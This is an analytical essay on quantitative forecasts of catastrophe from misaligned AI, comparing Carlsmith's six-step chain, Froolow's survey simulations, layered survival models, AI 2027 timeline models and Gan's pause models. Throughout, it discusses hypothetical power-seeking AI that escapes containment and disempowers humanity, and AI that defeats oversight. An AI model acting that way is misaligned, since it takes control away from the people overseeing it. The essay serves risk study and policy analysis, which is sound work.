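Reviewers who gave high probabilities at one step also tended to give high probabilities at the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at least 65 percent at every step, while Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel gave low probabilities at several. This correlation makes the variance of the log product about twice what it would be if each reviewer's answers were independent across steps.

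In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six questions to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Their combined answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three steps (80, 90 and 58 percent) and much lower on the last three (25, 5 and 40 percent). Disempowerment, the fifth step, again makes the largest difference. Replacing Carlsmith's 40 percent with their 5 percent divides the product by eight, while using either of their other two lower answers divides it by about two and a half.

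The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, but their six combined answers multiply to only 0.2 percent. Garfinkel reports a similar gap in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, having expected a couple of percent but getting 0.4 percent from the six answers. Garfinkel acknowledges that such a long chain of steps may bias the result downwards.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

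Carlsmith and the reviewers mostly gave one number per step. In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, a health economist writing as Froolow argued that uncertainty about those numbers makes a low risk much more likely than people suppose. Froolow wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at about 15 percent if someone builds AGI. The fund had said that an argument for less than 3 percent would count as a major change.

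Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that someone builds AGI and added a step to exclude cases where a person deliberately tells an AI to exterminate humanity.

For the simulation, Froolow picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Most of these synthetic forecasts therefore mix answers from several people.

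Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave a risk of 18.7 percent. The geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts was 1.6 percent. About 38 percent of these forecasts fell into the lowest category of risk and another 13 percent or so were still below 3 percent, while about 5 percent put the risk at 50 percent or more. (These figures come from the text of the essay. Readers' comments quote slightly different ones, such as 33.2 percent of forecasts below a risk of 1 percent.)

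The low results come from multiplying the answers together. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent doesn't change that. The result can't be higher than the lowest answer, however high the others are.

Froolow repeated the simulation on two other sets of data. The first contained only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. For the second, Froolow took the answers of Carlsmith and the reviewers, multiplied the odds by 1.5 and assumed that someone builds AGI, which brought the overall risk into line with the Future Fund's figure. Froolow calls this adjustment completely ad hoc. In both sets, 35 to 40 percent of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent, compared with about half in the main survey. The experts' forecasts were spread most evenly and had the highest geometric mean.

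The estimate held up less well when Froolow, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. The geometric mean rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10 percent, and together they gave 19 such answers. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few people, much as the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers depends on Thorstad.

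### Containment as the dividing line

Froolow also examined which step best separates low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, by comparing the distribution of answers at each step between synthetic forecasts with a risk below 3 percent and those with a risk above 35 percent. The answers about incentives were similar in both groups. The clearest useful difference was in Carlsmith's fifth step, the chance that a misaligned AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. Froolow treats this step as a question about containment, and suggests that if people would have at least about a 60 percent chance of containing such an AI, the world is very likely a low-risk one.

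Disagreement about containment also explains most of the gap between experts and other respondents. Experts put the chance that people would fail to correct a misbehaving AI at three in four, while the other respondents put it at roughly one in two. The two groups otherwise largely agreed.

This finding is partly arithmetic, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. An answer below 35 percent at any step therefore rules out a risk above 35 percent, so the step that best separates the two groups will tend to be the one where low answers are most common. After Froolow trimmed the extreme answers, containment was the only step where the remaining answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. The result shows where respondents disagree most, which helps direct research, but it is not evidence about how hard containment would be.

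The essay's summary and recommendations name containment as the best early sign of which world we live in, but its conclusion names the chance that alignment turns out to be easy. Carlsmith's reviewers split about equally over the same two steps, so the data may not strongly favour either.

### Does uncertainty lower the expected risk?

If the inputs to a product are independent, then

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y].

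If X and Y are independent, widening the range of either one without changing its mean leaves their expected product unchanged. A model like Froolow's draws each answer independently, so uncertainty alone cannot lower its expected risk, and the 1.6 percent figure comes from the choice of average.

Froolow used the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each of the n probabilities p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of their product, and converts the result back into a probability. This method gives very low forecasts much more weight than the ordinary mean does. In the example model, the ordinary mean of the 27 results is 17 percent, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 10.4 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is 11.3 percent. With the same beliefs about AI, a government would adopt a safeguard costing 12 percent of the harm if it used the ordinary mean, but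 reject it if it used either geometric mean.

Readers asked Froolow for several other averages, which show where the gap comes from.

| What is averaged | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each question, then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The first two figures in the ordinary-mean column agree almost exactly, as the equation implies. The 18.7 percent is a product of geometric means, and it is high because averaging odds also gives extra weight to answers near certainty. For answers of 50 and 99.9 percent, the ordinary mean is 75 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 97 percent. Such answers raise the average within a single step but hardly matter once the steps are multiplied together, because 99.9 percent and 99 percent have nearly the same effect on a product.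 The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent is therefore a difference between two unusual averages, neither of which is the expected risk.

One reader explained the objection with a bet. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The overall chance is 25 percent, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at 9 percent, and someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

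The table also shows a second effect, which comes from mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10 percent at each of six steps and another gives 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001 percent and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a simulation instead draws each step from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6 percent, because nearly every simulated forecast includes some of the low answers. In Froolow's survey, mixing lowered the ordinary mean from 17.3 to 9.65 percent. For the eight reviewers above, the individual products average 12.6 percent, and mixing their answers would lower the average to 7.8 percent.

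Whether to mix answers from different respondents depends on why each person's answers are correlated. Mixing removes a bias if pessimists' answers reflect a general mood that has little to do with the evidence. But if pessimists expect a common cause, such as very rapid progress that makes both alignment and containment harder, mixing removes a real dependence between the risks. Froolow found only modest correlations between most of the survey answers and judged the assumption of independence reasonable. Still, a change from 17.3 to 9.65 percent is large enough to matter, and it moves the estimate from above the Future Fund's own 15 percent to below it.

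### What survives of the argument

Froolow responds that the main point was the spread of possible worlds, not the choice of average. Any single figure hides that spread, and a funder should plan for it. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI for safety. In a low-risk world, governments might treat AI more like natural pandemics, with modest precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. A policy designed for a 10 percent risk could suit neither world.

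In two large comparisons cited in the discussion of the essay, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the ordinary mean for pooling several forecasters' opinions about one event. But the forecaster who cited them recommended the ordinary mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Froolow's defence is that the synthetic forecasts represent alternative worlds, only one of which is real. If so, the ordinary mean is the right one to use.

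The method came from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilizations, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord in 2018. The average number of civilizations is misleading in that problem. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilizations or none, the average is five billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to detect none. They asked how likely it is that there are no civilizations, and uncertainty about the number changes that probability. The chance of an AI catastrophe is already an average over the possibilities, so the same reasoning doesn't lower it.

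The distribution is still skewed. If half of the plausible combinations of inputs give a risk below 3 percent and the average is near 10 percent, a small number of very dangerous combinations must account for most of the expected harm. Someone who learned that the risk was in the upper half should raise their estimate a lot.

The survey may not measure this distribution. Two respondents might both answer 50 percent, one because she thinks the outcome depends on chance events that nobody can predict, and the other because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and nobody yet knows which. Only the second believes that research could reveal whether the risk is low or high. Froolow's spread measures disagreement between respondents' best guesses, which could be wider or narrower than any one respondent's uncertainty.

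### The MTAIR model

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built Carlsmith's six steps into Analytica, a program that represents a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and set the uncertainty of each. The model then combines the result with "outside view" arguments that do not depend on the six steps, such as those based on how often past predictions of catastrophe or transformative technology have come true.

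The developers used the model to test Froolow's claim. They kept the median of each step at Carlsmith's value and widened the distribution around it. The median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. The mean dropped only slightly, and only because they had held each step's median constant instead of its mean. They concluded that the fall in risk is illusory for any decision based on expected outcomes. They added that the same uncertainty would look alarming in a model where survival requires a chain of successes.

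The project later held a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. Much of the published account concerns what the steps mean, and it does not rank the six inputs by influence. The participants had the most trouble with alignment difficulty. Even if aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, careful developers might still build some and use them for defence. Anyone estimating the later steps has to average over worlds with such defenders, worlds where early accidents have led to strict controls, and worlds where a misaligned system appears too suddenly for any response. The participants suggested asking separately how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard aligned ones are to make. The wide disagreement at this step may therefore arise partly because people are answering different questions.

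The participants also wanted the outside view to count as much as the six steps combined, which was more than the model's default. This weight can matter as much as the steps themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six steps give a risk of 9 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent. Weighting the steps three times as heavily as the outside view gives 7 percent, and weighting them equally gives 5 percent. To get from 7 to 5 percent without changing the weights, a user would have to cut one of the six probabilities by about 30 percent.

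### Models of narrower harms

Models of harms that already occur, such as cyberattacks, can start from data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, first estimates the risk from cyberattacks without AI, then how much AI adds. It breaks each attack scenario into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Its evidence on AI includes scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

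Experts turn these indicators into estimates through a Delphi process, in which they see the group's answers and revise their own. Language models go through a similar process. A Bayesian network combines the estimates, and random sampling produces the results. These include the proportional increase in expected harm and the tactics that gain most from AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general approach.

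This design has practical advantages over a chain like Carlsmith's because analysts can compare the baseline with recorded attacks and update the AI estimates whenever a new model is tested. Its structure is still similar, since an attack usually has to succeed at several stages.

Ranking tactics by how much AI helps is also different from ranking inputs by how much uncertainty they add. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has four stages with success rates of 90, 80, 50 and 20 percent, so it works 7.2 percent of the time. Everyone agrees that AI will double the last rate to 40 percent, but nobody knows whether it will leave the third at 50 percent or raise it to 90. The attack would therefore succeed between 14 and 26 percent of the time. The last stage gains the most from AI, which makes it a natural place to strengthen defences, but the third stage is the one to test because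 it accounts for all of the uncertainty.

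## When does the form of the model matter more than its numbers?

Most of the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers was about the probabilities of the same six steps. The choice of those steps and the decision to multiply their probabilities are also assumptions. Modellers use the term "structural uncertainty" for uncertainty about which quantities a model contains, how they combine and in what order events can happen.

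No table of parameter values can reveal it, because every entry in the table comes from the same formula. The example model, P = D × M × (1 − 0.6C), treats the escape of dangerous AI as a single event with probability M. Suppose instead that three developers each build such an AI and each has an independent chance M of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − M)³, so

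P = D × (1 − (1 − M)³) × (1 − 0.6C).

With the same inputs and ranges, the new formula raises P at the central values from 13.1 to 32 percent. A low value of M reversed the decision to adopt the safeguard under the old formula, but under the new one it leaves P at 9.4 percent, still above the 7 percent threshold. Neither D nor C can reverse the decision alone either. The number of combinations that favour the safeguard rises from 17 to 24 of 27.

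The three developers might all use the same alignment method, in which case they would succeed or fail together and the original formula would be right. Their failures probably coincide only partly. An analyst who notices this could add a parameter for how far the failures coincide and vary it like any other, which turns a question about the model's form into one about its numbers.

Few people have looked for questions about model structure in AI risk. Froolow searched three online forums for formal models and found many methods for estimating parameters, including comparisons with the brain, expert surveys and prediction markets. But apart from a few incomplete attempts, Froolow found only one published structure, Carlsmith's.

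### Chains and alternatives

In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires every step to happen, so adding a step can only lower the estimated probability. Soares, the most pessimistic of the reviewers, objected that this treats catastrophe as an outcome that is hard to reach. One could just as well treat catastrophe as the default and list what must go right to avoid it.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival and describes four ways humanity could survive AI, with the main difficulty for each.

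| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such systems | Every actor gains by continuing, so the whole world has to agree |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources, and human plans to control AI |
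| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, without limit |

They treat the stories as layers of protection, which safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, and disaster happens only if every layer fails. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The next table gives their calculations for five imaginary forecasters. Each entry is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed, so higher entries mean lower risk.

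| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and over four layers this becomes a factor of 6,561. Someone who puts every layer between 5 and 25 percent gets a risk between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper prints 24 percent for the lower figure, which is what five layers would give.)

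Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5 percent, and support this with what is in effect a switching value. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, alignment and oversight must then have a combined chance of success of at least 75 percent. An optimist has to defend that figure against the difficulties listed above.

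These results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, while *AI Survival Stories* covers the next few thousand years. The paper also counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Destruction requires four failures, so its probability is still a product, and a fifth layer with an even chance of working would halve every figure in the last column. The results are higher only when each way of surviving looks doubtful. But asking how humanity will survive leads people to look for weak points in the ways it could survive, whereas asking whether AI will seize power leads them to look for weak points in the story of how it would. The same person could easily give contradictory answers to the two sets of questions,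 and comparing the answers is a simple way to test either set.

### Does splitting an event into stages lower the estimate?

Critics of long chains say that people who split an event into many stages and multiply the probabilities get too low a result, an error often called the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100 percent, so each extra stage lowers the product. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, so they underestimate how much those stages should raise the later probabilities.

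Someone who gives every stage an 80 percent chance will put the overall chance at 51 percent with three stages, 26 percent with six and 7 percent with twelve, even if all three lists describe the same event.

Defenders can reply that the multiplication is exact. If each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, splitting a stage in two leaves the product unchanged, because the new probabilities are higher. To get 26 percent from twelve stages, they have to average about 89 percent. The error therefore lies in the answers people give, and an analyst can look for it by merging two stages and asking again, or by asking for the overall probability directly. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 1 percent when asked directly and 0.2 percent through the six steps. Their answers were inconsistent, but the lower figure was not necessarily the mistaken one.

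The bias lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the chain ends in. If survival needed six things to go right, the forecaster who always answers 80 percent would put survival at 26 percent and catastrophe at 74 percent. Building one chain to catastrophe and another to survival would reveal the bias, because the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent.

The complaint is also that a chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's six steps cover AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, but not a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, so even a perfect estimate of the six steps is only a lower limit on the total risk of catastrophe involving AI.

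### Layers that depend on each other

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) accepts the formula in *AI Survival Stories* but argues that it misleads forecasters who have no information to put into it. Such a forecaster might give each layer an even chance, which leads to the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent. But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned, so if alignment fails, these methods of oversight fail too.

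Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. This lowers the chance that oversight works after alignment fails from 50 to 25 percent, which raises the risk of destruction to 9.4 percent. A ban on AI research is a crude form of oversight. Counting it as a third kind of method, unavailable once an attempted ban has failed, raises the risk to 10.4 percent.

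The exact figures are uncertain. Grossi assumes that aligned AI guarantees oversight. If alignment has a 50 percent chance, then oversight through aligned AI must have a 50 percent chance too, which is already the total chance assigned to oversight by any method. Other methods would then add nothing, and the risk would be 12.5 percent. Someone who had carefully estimated a 50 percent chance of oversight *given* that alignment has failed could keep the original 6.25 percent. The criticism is still a useful warning that giving each layer an even chance is not as neutral as it looks.

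Grossi's other objection is harder to answer by adjusting the numbers. In the model, a failed layer does no harm to the next one, but an attempted ban could cut off research funding and then collapse, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that arrives anyway. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where countries cut back research after accidents and arguably ended up running older, less safe reactors. An AI built after a failed ban might also regard humanity as a threat to its existence.

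Suppose a ban has only a 10 percent chance of lasting, and the moderate optimist's other numbers stay the same. Without any attempt at a ban, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. An attempt that does no harm when it fails cuts this to 11.25 percent. But if a failed attempt lowers the chances of alignment and oversight from 50 to 47 percent each, the benefit disappears, and any larger drop makes the attempt counterproductive. The original model can't produce that result with any values for its four inputs, because in that model trying for a ban always helps.

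Cappelen and colleagues describe a link of this kind. A serious accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so preventing accidents has a drawback if a ban is humanity's most likely way to survive. They suggest that people who believe this should work on using accidents to secure bans, and may prefer making AI companies pay for harm afterwards to requiring a licence in advance. Their risk formula has no variable for accidents, so it can't be used to test this suggestion.

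### Adding time to the model

Carlsmith's model also leaves out when things happen. In a later essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow compared the model to a hurdles race with a single runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. Froolow thought the better question was whether an AI catastrophe would happen before alignment is solved or some unrelated disaster occurs.

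The new model keeps Carlsmith's steps and gives each a duration. A simulation draws these durations at random from the answers to Froolow's 2022 survey, records which outcome comes first, and repeats the process thousands of times. The catastrophe does not happen in a run if alignment comes first, or if a pandemic, nuclear war or totalitarian takeover ends the run early. Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure.

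When dates were added to the model, the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment always arrives a few years too late. But about 20 percent of the responses put alignment before catastrophe, and a model without dates cannot count those cases.

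Comparing median dates is misleading here because the distributions overlap. Suppose the dates of catastrophe and alignment are normally distributed, with medians of 2055 and 2060 and standard deviations of 15 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 41 percent of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, because fast AI progress brings both forward, alignment comes first 30 percent of the time. The probability that alignment comes first therefore depends on the spread of the dates and their correlation as much as on the five-year gap.

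Much of the probability lost in the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent moved to the unrelated disasters, so that part of the fall is not reassuring. Some of the rest may come from counting alignment twice. Carlsmith's third step concerns how hard it is to build safe systems that people would still want to deploy, and a respondent who expects a solution by 2050 would already have allowed for it in their answer. Froolow tried to separate the two by treating alignment in the chain as the case where the problem is trivially easy, and alignment in the race as the case where it is hard but possible, but the survey respondents may not have made that distinction.

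Froolow acknowledges other limits. The model assumes that alignment arrives all at once and removes the entire risk, and that time is the main constraint, though it might be money or expertise. A variant that also counts a reliable test for misalignment as success lowers the estimated risk further. Froolow claims only that the new structure suits a question about dates better than Carlsmith's does.

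The effect of including time in the model depends on how soon AI arrives. In Froolow's model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, and each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If AI arrives early, alignment has little time to get ahead, so including time barely changes the estimate. Under the forecasts of late 2026, the change would be small unless AI speeds up alignment research as much as everything else.

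### New equations for the same forecast

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its own timeline model and reported how much the new structure changed the forecast, which is rare. The earlier model accompanied *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons to a chosen threshold, then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI speeding up research.

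A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique that year, mostly of the model's structure. In one of the two main forms of the trend, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026. The 10 percent was fixed in every run, so the Monte Carlo simulation could not show how much the result depended on it.

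The data could not determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched them closely. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date.

titotal also ran the equation for AI's effect on research backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added 3 to 30 percent. The more elaborate version of the model, which the developers preferred, began by fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of research tasks. The code never used that fit, and took the date from the forecasters' own judgment.

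Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and accepted some of its points but disagreed on method. The developers gave the 10 percent an uncertainty range in an updated model, agreed to correct the write-up, and conceded that a widely shared graph did not represent their simulations. They also argued that their preferred version depended less on the disputed curve. titotal replied that this version contained the same curve plus several more guesses.

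The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025 and, with Lifland's median parameters, forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The earlier model had given September 2028 with steady doublings and January 2027 with accelerating ones, so the forecast moved back by between three and five years. The developers broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Type | Delay |
|---|---|---|
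| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | Equations | 2 years |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | Equations | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | Inputs | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | Inputs | 1 year |

Three of the five years came from changes to the equations. Slower measured growth in time horizons, the main piece of new data, accounted for about seven months. The largest change corrected an unnoticed assumption in the old equations that improving software never gets harder, which meant that an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do the whole job.

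Some newspapers overstated how much AI Futures Project's timelines forecast had shifted. Several articles about the new model compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median, an error that *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects. These two measures differ even within a single forecast when its distribution has a long tail of late dates.

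New data in 2026 moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project calculated in August that full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

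The November evidence bears on the top row of the table. METR's estimate implies that AI was already speeding up research more than *AI 2027* had projected for that point. The new equations had delayed the forecast mainly by making this early effect smaller, so if METR is right, they probably reduced it too much. Even so, the old equations were wrong about diminishing returns, and any accurate date they produced could be the result of errors cancelling out.

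### Running several models

The usual response to structural uncertainty is to build more than one model and compare the answers. The AI Futures Project did this in August for its AI Futures Model, using three methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. It ran each method separately, gave each a weight, and mixed the results. Coding uplift got the most weight, partly because its trend is closer to a steady exponential, although time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is the least direct sign of coding ability.

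Weights are judgments, but an analyst can treat them as parameters and look for switching values. In the example, the original formula gives 13.1 percent and the version with three independent developers gives 32 percent. If the safeguard cost 20 percent of the harm, the two formulas would lead to opposite decisions. The weighted average reaches 20 percent when the second formula has a weight of about 36 percent. Two people who disagree about how independent the developers are could still agree on the decision if both set the weight above that figure or both set it below.

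A model's structure can also vary between runs of a single simulation. Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, thought that the model ignored AI's effect on chip production, which could shorten a slow takeoff, and unknown bottlenecks, which could lengthen a fast one. Halstead gave each run an equal chance of having its takeoff capped at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of runs. These corrections are crude, but they let the result account for mechanisms that nobody yet knows how to model.

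There remains the chance that every model on the list is wrong. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, considers this problem for very unlikely disasters, using the example of claims that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, the probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

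A calculation gives only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. For the strong optimist in the survival model, that chance is 0.01 percent. Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10 percent. The total risk is then 0.51 percent, about 50 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same allowance for error would change the example model's 13.1 percent to 12.9. The allowance therefore matters most for very low estimates, which can't be more reliable than the reasoning behind them.

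Nobody knows how much a risk estimate should allow for unknown possibilities. Grossi illustrates this by adding a layer for unknown ways to survive. If that layer has an even chance of working, the moderate optimist's risk halves, from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. If it contained four separate ways to survive, each with an even chance of working, the risk would drop to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that any estimate has to be conditional on an assumption about these unknowns. The example also leaves out unknown ways to fail, which would raise the risk.

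The developers' record shows how hard it is to know even the direction of a model's error. In 2025 Lifland's version of the *AI 2027* model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland moved this to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 still thought the later date looked better. Three months later the group was forecasting AI that surpasses the best human researchers in 2027. If that happens, December 2028 will have been closer than 2030, though still too late. Unknown mistakes can make an estimate too early or too late, so they are a better reason to widen a forecast than to move its median.

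## How do alignment difficulty and coordination affect the case for slowing AI?

The example model assumes that a coordinated slowdown removes 60 percent of the risk. The real benefit would depend on what developers can do with the extra time and on whether their rivals slow down too. A delay may only add months of exposure to dangerous systems if safety research achieves little, and a careful developer can lose its lead if a rival keeps going. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied both problems in three November 2026 papers that use the same simulated takeoff.

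### The takeoff model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI company from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An index of capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The company's computing power, K, doubles every six months, and the company divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability grows at the rate

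F′ = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of compute in capability research. Better models do faster research, so φ rises tenfold over the takeoff.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with every month spent at that level. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Knowledge reduces both terms in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff.

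*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from AI Futures Project published in August 2026, gives a 75 percent risk for a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months. It gives a 40 percent risk under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both percentages are judgments offered "for the sake of example", and the paper expresses high uncertainty about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

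Gan models the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, then calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A month of research at the usual level, 5 percent of compute, must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model uses this fitted productivity to measure alignment difficulty, so if alignment is twice as hard, a month of research produces half as much knowledge. The model is not evidence that a year's pause would help a great deal, because the calibration assumes that it does. It can only show how much less productive safety research could be before a conclusion fails.

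### How productive must safety research be?

Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. To prevent a foreign rival from taking the lead, it also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late.

With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from its use alone, about 57 times the cap. Reducing it by that factor takes 5.8 halvings. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, it learns 2.74 times as fast as usual and each halving takes 2.9 months. The time needed is therefore

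5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months.

The regulator has 30 months, made up of an 18-month takeoff at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. Both promises can hold only if the productivity of safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times its fitted value, which is the switching value.

Productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the AI. Gan also tests a policy that could work in practice, in which the company does only safety research for a year and then follows the full-speed path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the same path takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. With this policy, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Nobody knows whether any policy would let it keep them when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.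 The company's customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service.

The formula behind the 0.57 makes a one-way analysis easy.

| Change | Minimum productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Permitted delay is 6 months | 0.72 |
| Permitted delay is 24 months | 0.41 |
| Cap on hazard is half as high | 0.67 |
| Full-speed risk is 25 percent, same cap | 0.35 |
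| Full-speed risk is 25 percent, cap lowered in proportion | 0.57 |

The permitted delay matters more than the strictness of the cap, because each halving of the cap adds only 2.9 months of research. The last two rows show why Gan reports the same minimum at full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. Gan lowers the cap along with the risk. If a regulator kept the original cap, the promises would be much easier to keep when the full-speed risk is lower.

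Few people have an opinion about productivity measured this way, but they may have one about the 40 percent. Refitting the model to less hopeful judgments, with the full-speed risk and the cap unchanged, gives a switching value of about 59 percent for the risk that remains after a year's pause. Someone who thinks the risk would be higher than that should conclude that the two promises are incompatible.

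### When slowing down adds risk

A pause has a benefit and a cost, and both change during the takeoff. If the company afterwards resumes exactly the path it left, the hazard saved by each month of a short pause is

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9 of 18. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

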